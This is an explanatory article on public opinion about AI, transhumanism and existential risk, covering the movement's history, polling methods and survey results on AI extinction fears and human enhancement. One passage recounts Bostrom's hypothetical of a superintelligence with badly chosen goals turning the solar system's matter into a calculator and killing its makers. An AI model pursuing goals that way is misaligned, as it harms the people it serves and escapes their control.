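# What the public knows and feels about AI, transhumanism and existential risk

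## What transhumanism and existential risk mean, and how polls measure opinion

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of computer systems to do things that normally take human intelligence, such as writing, planning or proving theorems. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults, only 4% had heard nothing about AI and only 9% were unsure how it would affect the country over the next ten years. Of those surveyed, 42% expected its impact to be negative, 17% positive, and 32% equally good and bad.

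Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Much of the early thinking about very powerful AI, including the idea that it might end humanity, took place among transhumanists. Ordinary people came to worry about AI but not about transhumanism, which has stayed a small movement. Since the 1960s its members have promoted freezing bodies after death in the hope that later medicine could revive them, but "the masses did not line up for the ride", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. History explains part of the difference in public concern, and part may also come from how pollsters measure opinion, which is harder to do for an idea that people have never heard of.

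### What transhumanists propose

The *Oxford English Dictionary* added "transhumanism" in 2008, defining it as a belief that humanity can evolve beyond its present limits, especially through science and technology (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *OED adds "transhumanism"*, 2008). In practice, this broad term covers many proposals, and a person can like one and find another absurd.

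Life extension is probably the easiest to grasp. It means using medicine to slow or reverse ageing so that people live far longer than they do now. The idea is much older than the movement. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet imagined a time when people would die only from accidents or very gradual physical decline.

Cognitive enhancement means using drugs, genetic changes or implants to improve memory, concentration or intelligence. It is a form of human enhancement, which uses technology to raise a healthy person's abilities rather than treat an illness. Dreher (2023), in *Organisation und Ideologie des Transhumanismus*, draws the boundary at what a society regards as normal for a human body. He excludes glasses and hearing aids from transhumanism because they bring someone up to that level. He admits that the boundary is blurry. For example, Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind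 Briton, has an antenna in his skull that turns colours into sounds. It makes up for a deficit but also gives him a sense that nobody else has.

Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, launched cryonics, the freezing mentioned earlier, in 1962 with *The Prospect of Immortality*. He reasoned that chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures, so a body can be preserved in liquid nitrogen until doctors know how to repair both the damage from freezing and whatever caused the death. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, which hurt the idea's reputation.

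Mind uploading is the transfer of a human mind to a computer. As Bostrom describes it, a machine would scan a brain in fine detail, perhaps slice by slice under powerful microscopes. Software would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer would run the result, and if all went well, the person would wake up as software with their memories intact. Transhumanists disagree about whether the upload would be the same person, or a person at all.

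The inventor Ray Kurzweil has done the most to popularise another transhumanist idea, merging with machines. He expects human intelligence to become steadily less biological until no clear line separates people from their technology. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) argues that uploading and merging express the movement's central belief that a mind is fundamentally information and could therefore run on something other than a brain. He also reports serious objections from the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, who argues that a mind is inseparable from the matter in which it arises, and the philosopher John Searle, who argues that more computing power is a different kind of thing from consciousness.

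Bostrom writes that transhumanism does not depend on uploading or superintelligence being feasible, and he counts genetic screening of embryos, memory drugs and better prosthetics as part of the same agenda. Someone may approve of half the agenda without knowing the word "transhumanism", so the share of people who call themselves transhumanists could be very different from the share who like what transhumanists want.

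### The word and the movement

Writers usually credit the word "transhumanism" to Julian Huxley, the British evolutionary biologist and first director-general of UNESCO, but they disagree about the year. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, traces it to a private note of 11 February 1951, in which Huxley, with T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* in mind, wrote: "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He used the word in a lecture in Washington that April, and it reached a wider audience in 1957 as the title of an essay. Bostrom's history gives 1927, and many others have repeated that date. It seems to be a mix-up, since Huxley's *Religion Without Revelation* first appeared in 1927 and was revised in 1957.

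Julian Huxley may not have been the first to use the word "transhumanism". Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, found it in a talk that the French engineer Jean Coutrot gave in May 1939. They also mention a Canadian essayist, W. D. Lighthall, who wrote of Saint Paul's transhumanism in 1940. Coutrot was a friend of Julian's brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley, so the word could have passed through Aldous from Coutrot to Julian or from Julian to Coutrot. Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will ever settle the question.

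Huxley also meant something quite different by "transhumanism" from its modern sense. He did want humanity to take charge of its own evolution, and he was a committed eugenicist. But Farman points out that in his 1957 essay, Huxley called for techniques of spiritual development and left out the space travel and reproductive technology he liked to speculate about elsewhere.

Transhumanism became an organised movement in the late 1980s. In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine, its title a play on entropy, the tendency towards disorder. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its present sense, and the institute's email list brought together people with separate interests in cryonics, space colonies or nanotechnology. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce set up the World Transhumanist Association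 in 1998, partly to make transhumanism more respectable.

### From transhumanism to existential risk

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for taking it seriously. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people could. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument doesn't depend on wanting a longer life or a better memory, but the people who took it up in the 1990s were very often Extropians. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, had been active in the Extropians' online discussions, and Bostrom had been a member too.

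Bostrom gave the field its central term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope (whether they affect a person, a group or the whole world) and by intensity (whether the victims can recover). Existential risks are global and allow no recovery, so a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In one of his examples, the makers of a superintelligence with badly chosen goals ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing them in the process.

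The words about potential reflect transhumanist ideas. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four types, and one of these, the "crunch", is a future in which human life goes on but humanity never develops into something posthuman. Someone with no wish to become posthuman might call such a future fine, and Farman finds it paradoxical to count it as a risk to humanity at all. Later writers mostly use a more neutral wording, in which an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Few people who answer a poll will have the second half of that definition in mind. Where pollsters have asked only about extinction, "extinction risk" is the accurate name for what they measured.

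Transhumanism and the study of existential risk shared institutions as well as ideas. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, spent its early years mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. One of its first researchers, Anders Sandberg, was a fellow Extropian with a particular interest in uploading. In the early 2010s the institute largely wound down its enhancement work. Bostrom was then writing a book on catastrophic risks, and its chapter on AI grew into the whole book, published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. It became a bestseller.

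Critics emphasise this ancestry. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who group transhumanism with six related ideologies and trace the roots of the AI safety movement through them to eugenics. The historical link is hard to deny for the people and organisations involved. It is much less relevant to whether the warnings are right, because Good's argument would be just as strong or weak if transhumanists had never heard of it.

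*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a work on the theory of AI, credits Yudkowsky and especially Bostrom with getting long-term AI safety into the mainstream media. But the best-known voices there were physicists and entrepreneurs, and the public mostly heard the warnings from them. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) gives a timeline. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. In April 2014 Stephen Hawking, two other physicists and the AI researcher Stuart Russell published a widely noticed article on the dangers of AI. Elon Musk later said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and a long list of AI experts called in an open letter for research on making AI robust and beneficial. People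 could agree with that letter without having a view on transhumanist ideas such as cryonics.

The *Timeline of AI safety* on Timelines Wiki labels the years from 2013 to 2022 as the period in which AI safety went mainstream and separated from transhumanism. The Singularity Institute even sold the "Singularity" brand and took a new name. The separation was never complete. Farman describes how life extension, neural implants and uploading gained ground in Silicon Valley over roughly the same years, and Google set up a company to research longer lives. But that was a success with investors and founders, and it gave most people little reason to form an opinion. (The word "transhumanist" has also had a career as a term of abuse, which is another way for people to meet it.)

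### How a poll works

A poll estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a small sample, and the estimate depends first on how that sample was chosen. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. For example, a polling firm might draw home addresses at random and invite whoever lives there. The Annenberg survey used a panel of this kind, whose members join by invitation and answer questions online.

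An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, often for small payments. It is cheaper and faster to use than a probability sample, but nobody knows what chance any given person had of being included. People who volunteer for online surveys may also differ from their neighbours in relevant ways, such as how comfortable they are with technology, which could bias a poll about AI. Probability samples can also be biased, because many of the people invited never reply.

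Both kinds of poll use weighting to correct the imbalance. Suppose graduates make up 30% of a population but only 20% of a sample. Each graduate counts as 1.5 people (30 divided by 20) and everyone else as 0.875 (70 divided by 80). If 60% of the graduates and 40% of the others favour some policy, the raw figure is 44% and the weighted figure is 46%. The Annenberg researchers weighted by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region, among other things. Weighting can only correct for traits the pollster has measured. If keen users of AI are more likely to join a panel than other people of the same age and education, weighting by age and education won't remove that bias.

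Chance adds an error of its own, because another random sample would have given slightly different answers. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which is how much the share typically varies from one sample to the next. In about 95% of samples, the share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. With n = 1,330 and p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/1,330), or 0.0137, and the margin is 2.7 percentage points.

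The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a margin of error of 3.5 points, rather than the 2.7 points expected from a simple random sample of the same size, because the responses are weighted. When some people count for more than others, a few heavily weighted answers can move the result, so the sample carries less information than its size suggests. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. The survey's design effect was 1.68, so the margin grows by the square root of 1.68, or about 1.30, and 2.7 times 1.30 is about 3.5. The survey of 1,330 people is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 790.

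Margins of error are much wider for subgroups. The survey had 115 independents, and if the same design effect holds for them, their margin is close to 12 points. So although 52% of independents expect AI to have a negative impact, compared with 47% of Democrats, this is no evidence of a difference between the two groups. The gap between Democrats and Republicans (47% to 35%) is too large to explain by chance, since each group had more than 500 people.

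This arithmetic doesn't cover errors that come from the questions, and in surveys about AI the wording alone can shift the answers. Closed questions give people a list of answers, while open questions let them reply in their own words. Many people will say yes if asked whether AI is a danger, but if they are asked what dangers they see ahead, without any being named, only those who already had AI in mind will mention it. The share who mention it measures unprompted awareness of the danger, and it will usually be much smaller than the share who agree with a closed question.

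Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds compared with other issues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of adults think the government has done too little to regulate AI. That figure alone can't show whether they care about AI regulation as much as rent or health care, or whether they had thought about it at all in the previous month.

### Answers from people who had no opinion

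Some people who answer a poll had no opinion until they were asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, a problem the political scientist Philip Converse made famous. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) used surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers agreed poorly from one survey to the next. The correlations between answers two years apart ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

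On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, people's answers matched about as well four years apart as two years apart. If people had been changing their minds over time, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse concluded that a small group held firm views on that question and that the rest answered more or less at random.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply, reexamined the same surveys and rejected the thesis that only 20 to 30% of Americans have true attitudes on policy. It argued that a person can hold a real attitude and still give somewhat different answers on different days. That argument seems right, if limited, and it makes it hard to say how many non-attitudes any particular poll contains.

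George Bishop and his colleagues tested this more directly by asking about things that did not exist. In their best-known experiment, published in 1980, about a third of the people interviewed gave an opinion on repealing a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had made up. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, then studied why people do this. They used three invented issues in a survey experiment, which randomly assigns people different versions of a question so that any difference in the answers must come from the versions. They found that much of the effect came from pressure to answer, created by the way the question was put and by how the interviewer treated a "don't know".

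The Annenberg figures may reflect a similar effect. Only 1% of adults were unsure whether the government had done too little or too much about AI, but 33% were unsure whether Washington or the states should take the lead. One guess is that "not sure" was easier to choose on the second question, which seems likelier than the public being so much more certain about the amount of regulation than about who should regulate.

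Public opinion on transhumanism is very hard to measure. A pollster who asks about mind uploading has to explain it first, and for many respondents that explanation will be nearly everything they know about the subject. Their answers are still useful as first reactions to a description, but a different description might well have produced different answers. Polls about AI seem less prone to this problem, since nearly everyone has heard of AI and many people use it. But people can have opinions about chatbots or their own jobs for years and still have no view on the probability that superintelligence will cause human extinction when a pollster asks for one.

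## The 2018 American survey of AI attitudes and the instruments that followed

The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, also ran one of the first broad surveys of what Americans think about AI. Earlier polls had mostly covered narrower subjects such as automation and jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019), two political scientists at the institute's Center for the Governance of AI, asked about jobs but also about global catastrophes and whether machines that outperform people at nearly everything might end humanity.

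The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults from its opt-in panel in June 2018 and kept 2,000 who matched the adult population on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted their answers, partly by how they had voted in 2016. The survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT's release, and in a 2017 poll that Zhang and Dafoe cite, nearly half of Americans called themselves unfamiliar with AI. Many of the answers therefore probably reflect little or no existing opinion.

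### Support for AI, and its place among other risks

Before asking whether people supported developing AI, Zhang and Dafoe defined it for them as computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually need human intelligence, and that can do so without explicit instructions. Each person also saw five current uses, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translating languages, diagnosing skin cancer and blocking spam. After reading this, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% did neither and 10% didn't know. The list probably raised support, since hardly anything on it would frighten anyone (identifying people from their photos comes closest). A list that included autonomous weapons might well have produced less support.

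Support was higher among graduates (57%) than among people with no more than a high school education (29%), and higher among men (47%) than women (35%).

Before respondents read a definition of AI, the survey asked them about global risks, defined as things that could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population. Zhang and Dafoe took 15 risks from a World Economic Forum report and showed each person five. Respondents estimated how likely each one was within ten years and rated its impact from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic).

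AI ranked near the bottom for both likelihood and impact. Respondents rated its harmful consequences 45% likely on average, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest figure, compared with 69% for natural disasters. AI's average impact score was 2.29, above only the failure to address climate change. Weapons of mass destruction had the highest impact score, at 3.04.

Opinions were split despite that low average. About 15% of the people who rated AI in 2018 called its impact catastrophic, the same share as for a global recession, which averaged 2.61. AI's average was lower because 22% thought its impact would be minimal or minor, compared with 9% for a recession.

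The percentages are useful for little besides ranking the risks. The 15 average likelihoods together imply that about eight of these disasters would strike within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that people drifted towards the middle of the scale, the 40–60% band.

Answers to a later question give more reason for caution. On average, people gave a 58% chance that a failure of critical AI systems that kills at least 10% of all humans would affect large numbers of people around the world within ten years. That is higher than the 45% they had given to harmful consequences of AI in general. Yet they rated it the least important of 13 AI problems for governments and companies to manage, slightly below bias in hiring. Zhang and Dafoe think people rated its importance low because they thought it improbable. People did rate it among the least likely of the 13, but an average of 58% doesn't fit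 that explanation. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode about the survey (2019), Zhang said that questions about such failures are harder to ask, and that AI experts think about them much more than the public does.

### What people took "AI" to mean

Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned each person one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked, without defining the term, which of ten products used it. All ten use AI or machine learning. Of the 493 people who got "AI", 64% ticked social robots and 63% ticked virtual assistants such as Siri. Only 36% ticked Google Search, 29% Google Translate and 28% Netflix or Amazon recommendations. For many people, AI seems to have meant a machine that talks or moves by itself.

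Some of the undercount came from carelessness. Among people asked about "robotics", about a third did not tick industrial robots, and people who finished the survey unusually quickly or slowly were more likely to leave out such obvious answers. Zhang and Dafoe also mention the "AI effect", people's tendency to stop calling something AI once it becomes ordinary.

The survey randomised the wording of several other questions, mostly to little effect. 82% agreed that the technology needs careful management, with no detectable difference between versions that named AI, robots or both. Few people would probably disagree with such a statement, however it was worded. Another statement, that automation and AI will create more jobs than they eliminate, appeared with no time frame or with one of 10, 20 or 50 years. About half of each group disagreed. Anyone who had thought about the matter would presumably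 expect different things in 10 years and in 50, so perhaps many respondents reacted to "AI" and "jobs" and ignored the date.

One experiment did change some answers. Two groups read the same warning that an AI arms race between the United States and China could lead to catastrophic accidents with cyber and nuclear weapons. For one group, the text ended with Elon Musk calling such competition the most likely cause of a third world war. For the other, it ended with Stephen Hawking saying that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but could also do good.

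Among people who read no warning, 49% wanted more investment in military AI and 14% opposed it. The figures were 46% and 20% among those who read Musk's quotation, and 50% and 13% among those who read Hawking's. Only Musk's quotation, which warned of war, shifted opinion, and the effect was small. Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled out his warning.

### Machines that outperform people

The survey also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which Zhang and Dafoe defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks "better than the median human (today) at each task". The definition excluded tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service. This is a version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all tasks. The median forecast was a 54% chance that high-level machine intelligence would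 exist by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

The median of 54% comes from the way Zhang and Dafoe handled "I don't know" answers. People's forecasts were recorded in bands, and Zhang and Dafoe replaced each band with its midpoint, so 40–60% became 50%. For the 13% of people who said they didn't know, they used the average of everyone else's values, which was 54%. When all 2,000 values are put in order, the middle one is one of these filled-in values. This makes little difference to the result, since the median answer among people who did give a forecast was the 40–60% band.

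Zhang and Dafoe pooled the forecasts in another way and estimated that the public expected an even chance of such machines by 2026. AI researchers, in a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, had put the even chance at 2061. The researchers had a harder definition, which required machines to beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains a gap of 35 years, and point to a 2017 pilot survey whose respondents also gave early dates. But the pilot asked about systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is also easier to reach than the researchers' standard. On the podcast, Zhang suggested that the public may picture AI differently from experts, or may not understand what goes into developing it. Both explanations assume that the experts were nearer the truth, which seems much less obvious after the progress of the last few years.

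Support for developing such machines was lower than for AI in general, with 31% in favour and 27% against. Zhang and Dafoe then asked what their overall impact on humanity would be in the long run:

| Expected impact | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
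| Don't know | 18% |

The question can't show how many Americans expected extinction. The 12% figure includes people who expected something else, such as a permanent dictatorship with everybody still alive, because they would have chosen the same answer. It also leaves out some people who took the risk of extinction very seriously. Someone who thought the machines would probably be wonderful but had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone might have chosen "on balance good".

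The public's 12% also can't be compared directly with the experts' 9%. The 12% is the share of people who expected an "extremely bad" outcome, while the 9% is the average probability that AI researchers gave to that outcome when asked for the probability of each one. If everyone in a group gave an "extremely bad" outcome a 9% chance, nobody in the group would pick it as the expected outcome.

### Scales that average many answers

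Answers to any single question are noisy because one person misreads it and another reacts to one word. Psychologists therefore ask several questions about the same thing and average the answers, hoping the errors will cancel out.

To build such a scale, researchers write more statements than they need and try them on a sample of people. They then run a factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, and drop the statements that fit no group. Finally, they check that people's answers to the remaining statements are consistent with one another, and that the scores agree with scores from other scales that measure the same attitude.

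A widely used example is the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), by the psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway. People rate its 20 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and one extra item checks whether they are reading. According to *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2025), twelve statements are positive, such as "Artificial intelligence can provide new economic opportunities for this country", and eight are negative, such as "Artificial intelligence is used to spy on people". *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* quotes another negative statement, "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence".

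Researchers reverse the answers to the negative statements, so that a 5 counts as 1 and a 4 as 2, then average the positive and negative statements separately. A high score on the negative half therefore means that a person is not very worried. Schepman and Rodway advise against combining the halves into one total. That seems wise, since a combined score would make someone who was both excited and alarmed by AI look indifferent.

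The usual check on whether statements hang together is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, for k statements whose answers correlate with each other at r on average, it is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence* reports that alpha in the first GAAIS study was 0.88 for the positive half and 0.83 for the negative half. By the formula for alpha, both figures correspond to an average correlation of about 0.38 between statements, so the positive half has the higher alpha only because it has more statements. Alpha also can't show whether the statements measure the right thing, since people could consistently answer eight questions that all measure something else.

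Short scales save time but lose some reliability. The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) has only five statements, which *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* (2025) lists in full. Two measure acceptance: that the person trusts AI, and that it will benefit humankind. The other three measure fear. They are "I fear artificial intelligence", "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind", and a statement that many people will lose their jobs because of AI. People originally answered on a scale from 0 to 10, though some later studies use 1 to 5. In a German sample, alpha was 0.65 for acceptance and 0.66 for fear, according to *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters*. The fear items correlate at about 0.39, almost exactly like those of the GAAIS, so their alpha is low because there are only three of them.

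ATAI is unusual in mentioning the end of humanity. The GAAIS comes closest, with a statement that AI might take control of people. Grassini wrote an even shorter scale. He explains in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)* (2023) that his five-item draft softened ATAI's statement so that it did not directly suggest that AI would wipe out humankind.

Even ATAI's score reveals little about existential risk. If one person rates "I fear" at 3, "destroy humankind" at 5 and "job losses" at 1, and another rates them 3, 1 and 5, both get a fear score of 3, though the first expects the end of humanity and the second expects unemployment. Researchers could report the extinction item separately, but a single item is noisy, and this one is also vague because it specifies no date or probability. A 3 out of 5 might mean that the respondent sees a 50% chance, sees a 5% chance and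 considers that too high to deny, or has no idea.

The scales were built to measure how people feel about AI in general, and averaging fear of job losses with fear of extinction makes sense for that purpose.

### Asking for a probability or for a date

Forecasting questions call for a numerical answer and commonly take one of two forms. In a fixed-date question, respondents are given a year and estimate how likely an event is by then. In a fixed-probability question, they are given a probability, say 50%, and estimate the year by which the event will be that likely. If a respondent had a complete and consistent view of the future, their answers to both would be points on the same curve of probability over time.

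Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both formats. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults from an online panel, with quotas to make the sample representative, and 582 AI researchers, who were about 6% of those who received an invitation. The question was when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view, as people do when they see a colour or feel pain. Each person got one of the two formats. The medians were:

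| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such AI exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which the chance is 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which the chance is 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which the chance is 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

The two sets of answers roughly agree for the earlier years but not for the later ones. The public put the chance at 60% for 2100, but when asked what year it would reach 90%, they said 2075. The researchers gave 70% for 2100 in one format and 90% in the other.

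The likely cause is that people given the fixed-probability question could not choose "never". Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have produced dates that are too early. In a separate question, the median chance people gave that AI will never have subjective experience was 25% for the public and 10% for the researchers. Someone who gives "never" a 25% chance can't consistently name a year by which the chance of AI having subjective experience reaches 90%, because that chance can't exceed 75%. At least half the public gave "never" a chance of 25% or more, but people answering the fixed-probability question still had to name a year.

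Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and compared the years at which the curves crossed 50%. They found no significant difference between the two formats, or between researchers and the public. Format seems to matter less for the middle of a forecast than for its far end. This is a problem for fixed-probability questions about human extinction, because most people would presumably want to answer "never".

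Poll results also depend on which average is reported. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 5%, but the mean was 16% because a minority gave very high numbers. Either figure could appear in a headline as what "the average American" believes.

Asking about fixed dates may also distort answers. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, forecasts rose from 54% to 70% to 88% across three dates, but each person saw all three dates together and could tell that a later date should get a higher number. In the jobs experiment, where each person saw at most one time frame, the answers hardly differed. The two questions aren't the same, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the steady rise in the forecasts may come partly from showing people all the dates at once.

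### What goes wrong in AI polls, and what pollsters do about it

The Centre for the Governance of AI, which later left Oxford and became independent, has since reviewed the whole field. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 189 public surveys from 2014 to 2023 and describes common problems in such surveys, including some that affect any poll and some particular to AI.

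The wording and order of questions can affect survey answers, and long surveys tire people into answering hastily. An earlier question can bring something to mind that changes a later answer, and people also try to stay consistent with what they have already said. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents, for example, had to consider five global disasters before being asked whether they supported AI. Pollsters often randomise the order of questions so that such effects average out, but this survey always put the disasters first, so it is unclear whether they lowered support.

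Some survey answers are also meaningless. About 4% of people will tell a pollster that lizardmen control the world. The Pew Research Center found that 4–7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers, which leaned systematically towards the positive. Errors of this size hardly matter when 82% of people agree with a statement, but they could account for most of the apparent support for a rare belief. This is a serious worry for questions about the stranger transhumanist ideas. Attention checks help a little. In the study of subjective experience, the researchers removed 12 of the 838 members of the public who started the survey because they failed one.

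Pollsters can reduce non-attitudes by offering a "don't know" option and by asking how much people know about the subject. Only 11% of the questions in the database offered a "don't know" option. Zhang and Dafoe offered it on almost every question, and 18% of respondents chose it when asked about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence. If it had been left out and those respondents had answered in the same proportions as everyone else, the share choosing "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" would have been 14% instead of 12%.

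The review recommends averaging several questions per topic, as the attitude scales do, but 65% of the questions in the database were the only ones their survey asked on the topic. Sampling is often weak as well. Of 112 surveys, only 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or any other adjustment.

AI adds its own difficulties because the term covers chatbots, driverless cars and face recognition, and what it covers keeps changing. The review, though written by specialists, misreports a result from Zhang and Dafoe on wording. It says that using "AI" or "robots" made little difference when people said which products used them, but that result comes from the question about careful management. In the experiment with ten products, the term people saw changed the answers for nine.

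Trends in opinion are hard to measure when the subject keeps changing. Zhang and Dafoe tried to extend a question about jobs that the National Science Foundation had asked from 1983 to 2003. They found that the share of people who thought technology would create more jobs than it eliminated had fallen by 12 points since 2003, and the share answering "don't know" had risen by 18. But the old question was about "computers and factory automation" and was asked by telephone, while the new one was about "automation and AI" and was asked online, so the shift may come from the survey rather than from a change in opinion. Repeating the same questions in the same way for years avoids this problem, and a German project did so monthly from 2020 to 2024. When their review came out in January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no such tracker in the United States.

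They write that current polls are "not particularly useful yet" for understanding how the public thinks about the risks of AI, and they call for far more systematic studies.

Their advice to readers is simpler, which is to check the exact question and the full set of answers rather than rely on the headline. In one British survey, 43% of people thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% thought the risks were greater, and 14% thought the benefits were. A headline that gave only the last two figures would leave out the largest group and make it sound as if there were two pessimists for every optimist. Readers can only check this if pollsters publish enough detail, and just 17% of the publications in the database shared their raw data. Zhang and Dafoe's report prints its questions with a count for every answer, so readers can find out where the 54% came from.

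## The Swiss survey that asked about transhumanist beliefs and general AI together

Zhang and Dafoe asked about AI but not about human enhancement, so their survey can't show whether people who worried about superhuman machines would also have objected to making people superhuman. In 2025, Latzer, Festic and colleagues at the University of Zurich asked the same sample about both. In *Mensch-Technik-Beziehung im Wandel* (2025), they treat transhumanism as an ideology that drives much of what Silicon Valley's big companies build. They wanted to know how many ordinary Swiss people share it.

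The polling firm gfs.bern surveyed 1,078 internet users aged 14 and over between June and August 2025, online and in three languages. Excluding people who don't use the internet makes little difference in Switzerland, where 95% were online by 2021. Respondents came from two panels. People on one are slightly better educated and answer mainly out of interest, while people on the other are slightly less educated and answer more for the money, so combining them should offset some of the bias of each. The team then weighted the answers, but its stated margin of error of 2.98 points doesn't account for the weighting.

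### Four statements about improving people

The statements were about "converging technologies", an academic term for technologies that come from combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. None of them contained the word "transhumanism". The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each statement. Regular AI users are people who use a tool such as ChatGPT at least once a month.

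| Statement | Everyone | Regular AI users | Aged 14–19 | Aged 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging technologies can develop people's physical and mental abilities further | 21% | 30% | 30% | 11% |
| They can take humanity well beyond what biological evolution has achieved | 19% | 25% | 28% | 12% |
| Society and individuals have a moral duty to use them | 14% | 17% | 10–16% | 10–16% |
| They can solve nearly all of society's problems | 8% | 12% | 21% | 4% |

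Only 83 teenagers took part, so their figures could be off by nine or ten percentage points. Agreement with the duty statement was highest among people aged 30 to 49, at 19%. Men were more likely than women to agree with each of the four statements. Agreement ranged from 11% to 26% among men and from 6% to 15% among women.

Latzer and colleagues conclude that transhumanist belief is uncommon in Switzerland. That is probably right, but the abstract wording may have lowered the figures. The statement about abilities is mild, and anyone who thinks a memory drug might work one day should agree with it. People rated it from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and the published figure is only the share who agreed. Many of the other 79% may have picked the middle of the scale, a natural choice for someone who has just read the phrase "converging technologies" for the first time.

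The French research institute CRÉDOC got a very different response in June 2014, when it asked about human limits using the familiar example of sport. It reminded people that athletes break records every year in running, swimming and the long jump, and asked which of two opinions was closer to their own. It found that 62% thought people would go on pushing back human limits, and 37% thought humanity was gradually reaching them. The comparison is limited, because people can believe that athletes will run faster without endorsing brain implants, and the two surveys are eleven years apart.

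Only the duty statement concerns what people should do, which is central to transhumanism. The other three are predictions, and a person could believe all of them and be horrified. But the more strongly people believed that technology can develop human abilities, the higher they rated the benefits of converging technologies for society and for themselves. Agreement with the predictions therefore probably reflects some sympathy for transhumanism.

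The duty statement, on the other hand, is stronger than many transhumanists would accept. Bostrom, for example, has defended people's freedom to enhance themselves, which leaves everybody else free to stay as they are. Latzer and colleagues also asked about freedom, and 63% agreed that people should be entirely free to decide how far they use converging technologies to improve their abilities or well-being. The researchers take this as a sign that people want to be free *not* to use them, since so few share transhumanist ideas. That may be true of many respondents, but the statement covers both freedoms, and transhumanists ask for the freedom to enhance oneself. Support for transhumanism in Switzerland could be 8% or 63%, depending on which statement one takes to express it.

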